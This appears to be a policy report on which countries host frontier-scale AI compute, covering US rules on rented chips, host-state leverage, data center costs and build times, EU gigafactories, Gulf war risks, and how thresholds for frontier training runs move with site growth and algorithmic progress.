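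ChinaTalk expects some customers to get around the rule through intermediaries. US authorities are already investigating Megaspeed for suspected chip diversion; the company has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, wants to enforce a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. The rule currently does not cover data centers inside the United States, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia.

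The rule's effect depends mostly on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10% of China's rented compute that BIS blocks delays China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. A six-month delay would require blocking about half of that rented compute.

Chinese companies already expect to feel the effects. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models will slow. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, cites a person familiar with the developer Moonshot who said that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year. A consultant quoted by Hindustan Times thinks middlemen could lease chips in Japan or Kazakhstan instead.

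If BIS does enforce the rule, the US government will decide who may use a building in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. This is strong evidence that suppliers matter more than hosts. But it mostly shows that suppliers can keep users out. The rule gives US officials no way to enter the building, and BIS depends on data center operators to say who their customers are.

### What a host state can do

A host state controls the border, the police and usually the electricity supply. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta and his colleagues argue that states with AI compute on their territory are better placed to impose rules on AI systems than states without it. Malaysia has started to use this advantage. Its trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

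Hosts can also use their laws to change who owns and operates data centers. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, which has four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location. The act is meant to keep non-European providers from running cloud infrastructure for sensitive work. A host that can impose such rules without losing the data centers has power over foreign companies.

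Switching off a site is the quickest way for a host to use its leverage. It needs no technical skill, and the owner can do little about it from abroad. The harm to the user depends on how much other compute it has. Google has most of its compute elsewhere and could probably do without one campus in India. Chinese companies would find it much harder to replace their capacity in Johor, so Malaysia has more leverage over them than India has over Google.

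Seizing a site and using it is harder. The host would need engineers to keep the chips and network running and a team that can train a model. If it had both, ownership would not matter much for a single run. Nusajaya's projected 584,000 H100e are more than 36 times what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires. Malaysia could lose nine-tenths of the chips to sabotage or poor maintenance and still complete the run.

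But a state that seized chips would probably get no more from American suppliers. If the largest American site grew 2.5-fold a year, Nusajaya would fall from 40% of that site's size to under 10% in about 18 months. Oil is a poor comparison here, although *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) looks for lessons about AI in countries' fight for control of their oil. An oil field can stay valuable for decades after a government nationalizes it, while AI chips fall behind within a few years. Seizure therefore gives a state real power if the threshold for frontier scale stays fixed, but only briefly if the threshold keeps rising.

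Before a company builds a data center, it can choose among several countries, which is why India offers foreign cloud companies a long tax holiday. Once the buildings are up, the owner can't move them, so the host can demand more tax. But if the host wants the next campus, it can't demand too much, because the owner can take its next order of chips elsewhere.

A host can more easily find out how much hardware and power a data center uses than what it is computing. Customs officers can count imported servers, and the grid operator knows how much power a site draws. Neither can tell whether the chips are being used to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions. To find out, the host needs the operator's records or access to its systems. The host can demand these by law, and an operator with staff and billions of dollars of equipment in the country has good reason to comply.

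The host's position also depends on what else it needs from the supplier's government. Under the November rule, the United States may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or putting companies on its trade blacklist. Malaysia would have to weigh its income from Chinese tenants against its exports to the United States. China is much less exposed in its own data centers because Huawei can supply them with chips, though slower ones.

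Neither ownership nor chip supply gives a foreign government the right to send inspectors. The US government could order an American company to open its servers in Abu Dhabi, but US officials would still need the UAE's permission to enter the country. An agreement that relies on visits to data centers therefore needs the host's consent, even if the host owns none of the chips and could not replace them.

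## Whether announced data centers get built

The gigawatt sites planned outside the United States and China will add host states only if developers finish the buildings, power them and fill them with chips. If most of the planned sites open by 2030, capacity will spread to many states. If developers stop after their first 100 or 200 MW, few new states will pass even a 10% moving threshold.

Delays matter almost as much as cancellations because the threshold for frontier scale rises with the size of the largest American site. If that size grows 2.5-fold a year, a site that opens two years late must meet a threshold more than six times as high as if it had opened on time.

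### A financial model of one data center in ten countries

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) examine in *The Compute Coalition* why companies build AI data centers in some countries and not others. They work at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and argue that democracies should host more of the world's compute. Their financial model estimates what the same 100 MW site would be worth in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States.

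For each country, the model compares the costs of chips, construction, cooling, power, staff and taxes with twelve years of revenue. It assumes that customers initially pay $10 an hour for each Nvidia GB200 chip and use the chips 70% of the time. The price falls as newer chips come out, and the owner replaces the chips every four years. The model discounts future money at about 6% a year after inflation. It values the site at the end of the twelve years at eight times its average annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. In the model, a typical American site is worth about $10 billion in total.

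The developer can either wait for a grid connection or start with on-site gas turbines or engines and connect to the grid later. The published results are averages of the two options.

The model leaves out China, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, which are large gaps for anyone counting host states. It also assumes that a site earns the same revenue everywhere, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Amazon and Google charge about 23% more for AI chips in South Korea.

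A 100 MW site is also no longer frontier scale. The largest sites reached that size in mid-2024, and at Colossus 2's efficiency, 100 MW of IT power would provide 8% of Colossus 2's compute. The financial results should be similar for a gigawatt site, because most costs rise in proportion to size. Building times may differ, because on-site gas works well for a few hundred megawatts but is much harder to use for several gigawatts.

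### Why a delay costs more than expensive power

The table shows how much value an American site loses in the model under different changes.

| Change | Loss over the site's life |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
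| Price of on-site turbines doubles | $168 million |

A six-month delay costs more than half as much as a one-year delay because the model counts cash year by year. A slightly longer delay can push billions of dollars of chip purchases into the following year, which offsets part of the loss.

Most of the cost of a delay seems to come from discounting. If an owner receives $10 billion of value a year late, at a 6% discount rate, the loss is:

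$10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) ≈ $566 million

That is close to the model's $543 million. At 4%, the same calculation gives about $385 million, which is less than the cost of doubling the electricity price. So whether delay costs more than doubling the electricity price depends on the discount rate. The 6% rate is an estimate for big technology companies, and smaller firms usually pay more for capital, so delays hurt them more.

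Electricity matters less because it is a small part of the budget. At the model's US price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 100 MW all year costs about $66 million. The site initially earns nearly $200 million a month, so about ten days of revenue covers a year's power. Cheap land and labor don't help much either. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of the cost of building a site, according to Bank of America, and its price is similar around the world.

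A company that trains its own AI systems may lose more from a delay than the model implies. If its site opens late, its next system may be late too, and customers may go to a competitor.

The UAE ranks first in the model, with a site there worth 3.5% more than one in the United States, and Germany ranks last. A one-year delay would move the United States from second to fifth, because Finland, Canada and India are close behind it. If American projects were built nine months faster, the United States would overtake the UAE. India could rise from fifth to second by building a year faster. Its new tax holiday, which the model leaves out, might lift it above the United States even without faster construction.

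These differences are too small to determine where companies build. A 5% increase in revenue raises a site's value by 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's lead over the United States, so a company with enough customers in a slow country could still do well there. Even if the United States fell to fifth, it would remain a host state under any threshold.

### How long projects take

Time to power is the time from a project's approval, when the developer has its main permits and a confirmed source of power, to its first running chips. It excludes earlier planning and the later build-out to full capacity, which takes about another year for a 100 MW site. The last two columns of the table show when a typical project would need approval, counted back from the end of 2030.

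| Country | Time to power | Latest approval for first chips by end of 2030 | Latest approval for a full 100 MW by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE (before the war) | 22 months | February 2029 | February 2028 |
| United States | 24 months | December 2028 | December 2027 |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | February 2028 | February 2027 |
| South Korea | 40 months | August 2027 | August 2026 |
| Germany | 42 months | June 2027 | June 2026 |

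In South Korea and Germany, a typical project approved today would not reach 100 MW by the end of 2030. GS plans to have its first 100 MW in Donghae ready within 19 months of breaking ground. At the typical Korean pace, the first chips there would run in March 2030, and even that could be optimistic because GS has not named a power supplier. Google's schedule in Visakhapatnam is more realistic because it allows 32 months from the start of construction to the opening of the first phase.

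The estimate for the United States has the best evidence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues used 20 American sites from Epoch AI's registry. Projects with their own power took an average of 13 months, and those on the grid took 25. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because grid queues have grown and the registry may favor unusually fast projects. For other countries, they relied on their judgment of a few projects. Their figure for grid-connected sites in India is based mainly on two data centers built by one company, Colt. Their 22-month estimate for the UAE is based largely on projections for Stargate UAE, which has not opened.

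Waiting for a grid connection causes most of the delay. New data centers can wait up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and Northern Virginia, and five to seven in the United Kingdom, but under three in Malaysia. American developers can avoid Northern Virginia's wait by building in Texas, where power plants may connect before the grid operator has finished every upgrade, while developers who want to build in the Netherlands have fewer alternatives.

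Equipment is also scarce. North American buyers wait more than two years on average, and sometimes as long as five, for large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. On-site power can still save a year or more, but developers who haven't ordered turbines yet will find it harder to copy the fastest American projects.

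### Stargate Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has progressed quickly. Its operator, Crusoe, applied on January 11, 2025 for a permit to run ten gas turbines, and Texas granted it eleven days later. The first Nvidia chips arrived that June. By December, the site had an estimated 100,000 GB200s running, with more than 200 MW of computing capacity.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the first phase, with 147 MW of power, took 13 months to complete, but elsewhere they cite an Epoch AI estimate of about 16 months from the start of construction. On either figure, Crusoe must have started building in 2024, before it had the turbine permit. Amazon also built its site in New Carlisle, Indiana, while air-quality permitting was still under way, and had nearly 500 MW running there within 18 months.

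If each of Abilene's chips counts as about 2.5 H100e, like a B200, the site had about 250,000 H100e by the end of 2025, or 17% of Colossus 2's present compute. At Abilene's pace, a country could therefore go from an empty field to a site above today's 10% threshold in less than two years.

Few countries are likely to manage this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a 100 MW data center in Mumbai that Colt needed six years to open, but they count from when Colt bought the land. In their appendix, they put Colt's projects in Mumbai and Chennai at about three and a half years, which is a fairer comparison and still more than twice as long as Abilene took.

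### The EU's gigafactories

The European Union announced its AI gigafactories in February 2025. In June, the month that Abilene got its first chips, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest from possible builders. It planned to hold the competition to select builders at the end of that year, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs the competition, did not publish its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) until July 30, 2026.

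The deadline for bids, originally November 12, has since moved several times. On October 22, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived and that Brussels had moved the date to December 3. Two weeks later, EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium-sized sites until February 4, 2027, so that governments could finish their budgets. On November 25, it extended the deadline for the large sites again, to December 30.

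Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the delay "very regrettable" in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She said member states had asked for more time and that she hoped projects would start within a year. The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and begin construction that year, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

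The EU's AI gigafactories must open within 18 months of the contract, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. If a winning bidder signs in mid-2027, its site should be running by the end of 2028, nearly four years after the EU announced the program.

Funding is one obstacle to the EU's planned AI gigafactories. The EU hopes to raise about €30 billion, including €20 billion from private investors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) counts only about €1 billion as a firm EU commitment, which member states are expected to match. Most of the rest of the EU's share depends on its next long-term budget. The Czech newspaper e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* reports that planned public support has fallen from €20 billion to €10 billion.

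Possible bidders also doubt that there will be enough customers. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, relaying another outlet's reporting, cites industry experts who think very few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. The rules call for an equal split between training and running models, but the experts estimate demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running them. Public money would pay only for chips, not for buildings, staff or electricity.

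Even if they open on time, the gigafactories will be small by the standards of 2028. The call provides for up to four medium-sized sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and up to three large ones with at least 100,000. A medium-sized site would start with only 25,000, according to Agence Europe. If these were B200s, they would provide about 62,500 H100e, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run but below the fixed threshold of 100,000 H100e.

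Portugal wants to host one of the large gigafactories and has promised it a grid connection of 260 megavolt-amperes, or at most 260 MW. That would support about 440,000 H100e at the 1,700 H100e per megawatt that Epoch AI assumes for a Korean site due in 2028. The 10% moving threshold could be about 920,000 H100e by the end of 2028. A large gigafactory could therefore make Portugal a host under a fixed threshold, but probably not under a moving one.

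Some private projects in Europe do not depend on this competition. Mistral, the French developer, invested billions in data centers in France and Sweden in early 2026. The Czech company České Radiokomunikace wants to build a gigafactory near Prague. It is already building a data center there and plans to open it whether or not it wins EU support, according to e15.

### The Gulf after the war with Iran

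The UAE had the shortest time to power before the war. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers there. An Iranian military video in April named Stargate UAE as a target, and in October a former commander of the Revolutionary Guard warned that AI facilities in the region could be attacked if fighting resumed, according to The National.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a short war and a long one, with the following results for a 100 MW site in the UAE.

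| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction and other non-computing costs | None | 10% | 20% |
| Annual war insurance, as a share of building and equipment costs | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with a US site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the long-war scenario, the UAE falls to sixth of the ten countries. The estimates are very uncertain, and the insurance assumption looks low. One estimate put the price of war insurance in the Gulf after the fighting began at $5 million for $100 million of coverage, nineteen times the earlier price. If an owner paid that rate every year to insure a whole site, the premium would be 5% of the site's cost, five times what the model assumes for a long war. The premium for the $30 billion first cluster in Abu Dhabi would be $1.5 billion a year. Insurers also reduced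 the amounts they would cover, so an owner might not be able to buy that much insurance.

The war also disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which import building materials, and may make it harder to attract engineers. The smaller sites that may replace the UAE's planned 5 GW campus would be hardened against attack, Stan reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026). The National reports that they would have underground facilities, air defenses and duplicate power and cooling systems. Each extra site needs its own grid connection, so the UAE may lose some of its advantage in building quickly. Splitting a large cluster can also slow a training run.

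None of this seems to have stopped the first phase. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that an executive at a state AI company said work on Stargate UAE "never stopped" and the first 200 MW were almost finished. The executive has an interest in reassuring investors, and The National considered progress unclear in late October. If this phase opens by the end of December, construction will have taken about a year and a half, not much longer than the first phase at Abilene.

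The financial model probably overstates how much a war would deter this project. It describes a company that can choose among ten countries, but G42, which is building the site, answers to the president's brother and has reasons beyond profit to build at home. Foreign partners such as OpenAI and Oracle have more choice, because they can finish the first gigawatt and put their next chips in Texas.

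Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI projection of January 2028 for completing that gigawatt, while another Epoch AI estimate gives 2029.

### Chips, licenses, money and local opposition

A finished data center can stand empty for months, because chips are usually the last thing to arrive. Chips are also by far the most expensive part of a site, so a developer can start building before it has the money to buy them. National programs are particularly at risk of delays, since chip suppliers tend to serve their largest regular customers first. The EU has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help gigafactories get chips, but letters of intent are weaker evidence of future supply than orders.

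US export rules favor companies with an American parent, so licenses are a bigger obstacle to independent national programs than to sites Microsoft or Google might build in the same countries.

In the model, a big technology company pays for its site out of its own cash. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley forecast that the industry will spend $2.9 trillion on data centers through 2029, with such companies paying for only about $1.4 trillion and lenders and other investors covering the rest. Oracle, a partner in Stargate UAE, has relied mainly on debt. When a borrower's project runs late, interest accumulates before the site earns anything, and lenders may renegotiate or withdraw.

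Local opposition to data centers is growing in the United States, where many people worry about electricity prices, the environment and jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers. It is unlikely to pass, but local campaigns and lawsuits can delay individual projects for years. The model's American estimate assumes a favorable state such as Texas.

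Opposition in one American state would probably move sites to another without changing the number of host countries. If a country has only one large project, a single lawsuit or failed loan could keep it from becoming a host.

### How much of the announced capacity is likely to open

A completion rate would ideally come from a list of every large project announced in a given year and its outcome. Such a list would still be hard to interpret for gigawatt AI sites, because many date only from 2025 or 2026 and have not had time to succeed or fail.

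Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data center power requests in the United States "vanish" when developers have to pay. The share of real projects that fail is probably lower, because a developer may ask for power in three places, build in one and drop the other two.

Developers have started building about 3.4 GW, or 31%, of the 10.9 GW planned at five sites or hubs abroad (Abu Dhabi, Oxagon, Visakhapatnam, Donghae and Ulsan). Including the 3 GW project in southwestern South Korea lowers the share to 24%.

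The table gives rough ranges for the share of capacity that will have running chips by the end of 2030. These ranges are judgments based on the evidence above, not measured completion rates.

| | Under construction now | Announced only |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80–95% | 30–60% |
| Other countries, without China | 60–85% | 5–25% |

The range for American sites under construction is high because four years is twice as long as a site typically takes to get power, and many of the owners can pay with their own cash. For American projects that have only been announced, the low end is close to one third, the share of power requests that remain after a fee is charged. The high end allows for the possibility that some of the dropped requests may have been duplicates.

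Sites under construction abroad face more risks. Donghae has no named tenant, the Gulf could see more fighting, and some buyers need export licenses. Projects abroad that have not started construction are much less likely to be built. In most countries, a gigawatt site would need approval within the next year or two, and many projects still lack a power supply or a customer.

If 31% of planned capacity abroad is under construction, these ranges imply that about 20% to 45% of the total will be running by the end of 2030. The rest could still be built later. A planned 720 MW data center in Northumberland, in northern England, is due to open in 2030 and reach full size in 2036.

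These are percentages of gigawatts, not of countries. Developers build large campuses in phases, and one finished phase can be enough to make a state a host. If G42 abandoned four of its five planned gigawatts, the UAE would still have a site nearly as large as Colossus 2 is today.

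## How much compute a frontier training run will need

A site that opens in 2028 will compete with American sites much larger than any that exist today, so a country can build quickly and still fall short of frontier scale. Meanwhile, better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. A newcomer could therefore fall further behind the leaders every year and still become able to train a model as capable as today's best.

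### Growth of the largest site

The largest known AI data center had about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024. At the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 had 1.475 million, more than eighteen times as many. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the records up to May 2026 and found that the computing capacity of the largest site doubles about every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. The November figure for Colossus 2 lies almost exactly on that trend.

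The record for IT power has grown more slowly, doubling about every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The difference comes from newer chips, which do more computing per watt. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives an improvement in computing per watt of about 1.4-fold a year. Individual sites fit that rate. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100e per megawatt in September 2024, and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should have about 2,200 in January 2028.

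Both growth rates are uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the calculations with random errors added to the sizes and dates, the results mostly ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 for computing capacity and from 1.5 to 2.9 for power.

A country that can buy the newest chips only has to keep up with the growth in the power that frontier training runs need. China also has to make up for slower chips, so a Chinese site needs more power than an American one to do the same computing.

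The table lists the sites that Epoch AI expects to set new records through May 2028, all in the United States. The computing forecasts date from June 2026 and the power forecasts from September. A dash means Epoch AI does not list the site as a record holder on that measure.

| Site | Chip owner | Expected date | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (expansion) | xAI | February 2027 | – | 1,531 MW |
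| Goodnight | Google | October 2027 | 2.0 million | – |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Unknown | November 2027 | 3.5 million | – |
| Hyperion | Meta | January 2028 | 3.7 million | 1,676 MW |
| New Carlisle (expansion) | Amazon | March 2028 | – | 1,925 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (expansion) | Microsoft | May 2028 | – | 2,263 MW |

The three power records expected in 2028 are about half as large as the trend predicts. A line fitted to the projected sites rises just 1.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown because there are few sites. Hyperion's computing capacity is closer to the trend, at about 70% of the predicted value.

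Such forecasts can go wrong quickly. In June, Epoch AI expected that no site would have much more than the 1.1 million H100e projected for Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Within months, Colossus 2 itself had exceeded that figure by a third.

If Fairwater Wisconsin matches Hyperion's computing power per megawatt, it will have about 5 million H100e in May 2028, which would put the 10% threshold at 500,000 H100e. The threshold would still be 500,000 in December if no larger site opened that year. With growth in line with chip sales, it would be 920,000, and with growth of 3.3-fold a year, 1.6 million. The 500,000 figure could easily be too low, since the fastest developers build a site in less than two years and could still start a larger one in time.

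### Newcomers that pass the bar and fall back

Indonesia has probably met the 10% threshold once already. Oracle's site on Batam had an estimated 84,000 H100e in April 2026, or 12% of the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle site, then the largest. By the end of November, 84,000 H100e was less than 6% of Colossus 2's capacity.

The same could happen in Portugal. Epoch AI expects Start Campus's site in Sines, which Microsoft uses, to grow from 32,000 H100e in April 2026 to 470,000 by the end of September 2027. That would be 23% of Goodnight's capacity in October 2027 and 13% of Hyperion's in January 2028, but only 9% of Fairwater Wisconsin's in May 2028. Without another expansion, Portugal would be a host for about eight months.

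The UAE has a better chance of staying above the bar. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will reach 2 million H100e in January 2028, which would give it 54% of Hyperion's capacity. By May, it would have about 40% of Fairwater Wisconsin's capacity. A delay until 2029 would reduce its share further, but probably not below 10%.

The smaller estimates outside the United States are uncertain. Epoch AI's June data put Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 130,000 H100e, four times the figure in the later copy of the registry. A revision that large for Batam or Sines could change whether Indonesia or Portugal ever met the threshold.

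### The largest known runs

When a model's size and training data are public, researchers usually estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words and word fragments), then by six. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 250 billion parameters trained on 7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 FLOP.

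Developers of closed models rarely publish how much compute they use for training. Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and it labels this estimate low-precision. Estimating compute from scores becomes less reliable as training methods improve, because a model can then reach the same score with less compute.

Grok 4, an xAI model from July 2025, was the largest training run for which Epoch AI had a compute estimate in mid-2026. The next table uses figures from *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch AI's data. The last column shows how many H100e would complete each run in 90 days at the 8-bit rate and 40% utilization.

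| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | H100e for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | 81,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 4 × 10^26 | 65,000 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 3 × 10^26 | 51,000 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6 × 10^25 | 10,000 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | Meta | 5 × 10^25 | 8,000 |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | 4 × 10^25 | 6,500 |

These numbers are small compared with the capacity of current sites. Huawei's Horinger site, with 81,000 H100e, could barely complete a run the size of Grok 4 if all its chips worked together as well as the calculation assumes. CoreWeave's site in Norway has five times the compute GPT-5 would need.

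GPT-5 also shows that the newest model doesn't always come from the largest training run. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. OpenAI used about a sixteenth of that. Many people had found the much larger GPT-4.5 disappointing, and Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

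No solid public estimate exists of the compute used to train the closed frontier models of 2026. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. If it grew at that rate for a year after Grok 4, a frontier run in mid-2026 would use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 400,000 H100e 90 days. Colossus 2 could complete that run in 25 days and Nusajaya in about two months, while a site at today's 10% threshold would take eight months. A state can therefore pass that threshold and still be unable to complete runs as large as the leaders' in the same time.

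Training compute has grown faster than the sites. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, or about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. Developers can cover this gap for a while by training for longer or using shorter number formats, but a model that takes too long to train is out of date by the time it is finished.

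### Why a run uses only part of a developer's chips

OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier, according to Epoch AI. A 90-day run the size of Grok 4's would use less than 5% of them, and even the hypothetical run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP would use about a quarter.

Most of the other chips are in use, some answering customers' questions and many running experiments. Denain and Wu explain in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that before the final run, developers test ideas at different scales, generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release. Their evidence comes partly from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their finances when they went public.

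A developer also cannot simply combine all its chips in one training run, because they are spread across many sites. The largest site in the world had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, little more than a quarter of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that an owner can also divide a single data center among many jobs and users.

A state that wants to develop frontier models independently needs chips for experiments as well as for the final run, so it must buy more than the final run alone would require. But a state that already knows which methods work, from published research or a leak, can skip many of those experiments. The second case is more worrying for a treaty, because the state could break the limit with only enough chips for one run.

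### Algorithmic progress

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, for example by choosing better data or changing the network's structure. This is called algorithmic progress, and an annual rate of 3 means that training a model of the same ability takes a third as much compute as it did a year earlier.

Published estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

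| Annual reduction in compute | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|
| About 3-fold | Compute needed to predict text equally well |
| About 6-fold | Compute needed for the same overall score across many benchmarks |
| 16- to 60-fold | Compute that later models need to catch up with a score first reached by a leading model |

The 3-fold estimate is probably too low for modern systems because it leaves out much of what developers do after a model has learned to predict text, such as training it to reason. The catch-up estimates are probably too high because later developers are more likely to tune their models to the benchmarks, and some test questions may have leaked into the training data. Later models also tend to reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

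Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, can also reduce the compute needed to catch up. Epoch AI discusses it as one way for developers with little compute to compete with those that have more. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. Distillation works only after someone else has trained the stronger model, so it can help a follower get close but not take the lead.

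Suppose that training a model with a certain ability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, the compute used to train Grok 4. After four years, the requirement falls by a factor of 3^4 = 81 if it shrinks 3-fold each year, and by a factor of 6^4 = 1,296 if it shrinks 6-fold each year.

| Years from now | FLOP at 3-fold | H100e for 90 days | FLOP at 6-fold | H100e for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 81,000 | 5 × 10^26 | 81,000 |
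| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 27,000 | 8.3 × 10^25 | 14,000 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 9,000 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2,300 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3,000 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 380 |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 1,000 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 63 |

The same calculation at a 16-fold rate gives a run that needs little more than one H100, and at 60-fold a single H100 would finish in 14 hours. These results are hard to believe. The catch-up rates may describe the first year or two after a breakthrough but are a poor basis for a four-year forecast. Even the 6-fold column assumes that researchers will keep finding savings after they have used the easiest ones.

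Progress could also speed up. According to Globaia's summary, the independent evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic from August to October 2026 and judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup. If so, the developers with the best models will probably benefit first.

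The leaders can use better algorithms too, and on larger sites, so algorithmic progress does little to reduce a newcomer's disadvantage at any given moment. It does shorten the newcomer's wait to match what the leader can do today. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute needs methods ten times as efficient, which takes about 25 months at the 3-fold annual rate and about 15 at the 6-fold rate. If the country's compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, the waits shorten to 14 and 10 months.

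A state at the 10% threshold would therefore be roughly one to two years behind the leader if it learns the leader's methods and its engineers can use them, and further behind if the leader keeps those methods secret.

### Training across several sites

Developers could also spread a run over several sites instead of using one large one. The main obstacle is the amount of data the sites must exchange, because the chips in an ordinary run combine their adjustments to the model after every step.

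For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of adjustments at two bytes per parameter is 2 terabytes. Sending it over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds. If the computing for each step takes 20 seconds, the chips spend almost nine-tenths of their time waiting. A link a hundred times faster would cut the transfer to 1.6 seconds, but the developer has to build or lease that capacity between the sites.

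Alternatively, each site can train its own copy of the model for 100 steps before the sites combine results. Waiting then takes only about 7% of the time, even over the slow link. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the developer may need more compute to get an equally good model. Compressing the adjustments also saves time but can lose information. Distance matters less than bandwidth, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber in about five milliseconds.

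In June 2026 Epoch AI described training across several campuses as uncommon, although developers had demonstrated it below frontier scale.

If training across many sites became routine at the frontier, China would gain proportionally more than the United States. China has about 3.2 million H100e on the customs estimate, roughly 40 times as many as at Horinger. The United States has about 23 million, or 16 times as many as at Colossus 2. China's largest known site has 5.5% of the capacity of the largest American one. If each country could use all its chips together, China would have about 14% as much capacity as the United States and pass the 10% threshold. But neither government could easily take every chip away from its present users, and China's chips include several incompatible types.

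Smaller countries would gain less from connecting sites. Portugal or Norway would still need enough of them, and American developers could connect theirs too. For example, Amazon's New Carlisle and Madison sites, both of which Anthropic uses, would together have about 1.3 million H100e.

### Which threshold suits which question

The growth of the largest site matters most in determining who can match the leaders. A newcomer has to expand its site about as fast as the Americans expand theirs, regardless of changes in algorithms. Training across several sites could still change whether China can match them. A moving threshold reflects this competition, but if multi-site training becomes common, the threshold should be based on a country's connected capacity instead of its largest site.

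Algorithmic progress matters far more for the spread of a fixed dangerous capability, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon. A country with a single site of 10,000 H100e has 0.7% of Colossus 2's capacity. If that site never expands and the largest site grows 2.5-fold a year, the country's share of the largest site's capacity will fall to about 0.1% after two years, leaving it further below a threshold that rises with the largest site. But it could still train a model equal to Grok 4 in a 90-day run after about 23 months if algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year, or after about 14 months if it is 6-fold.

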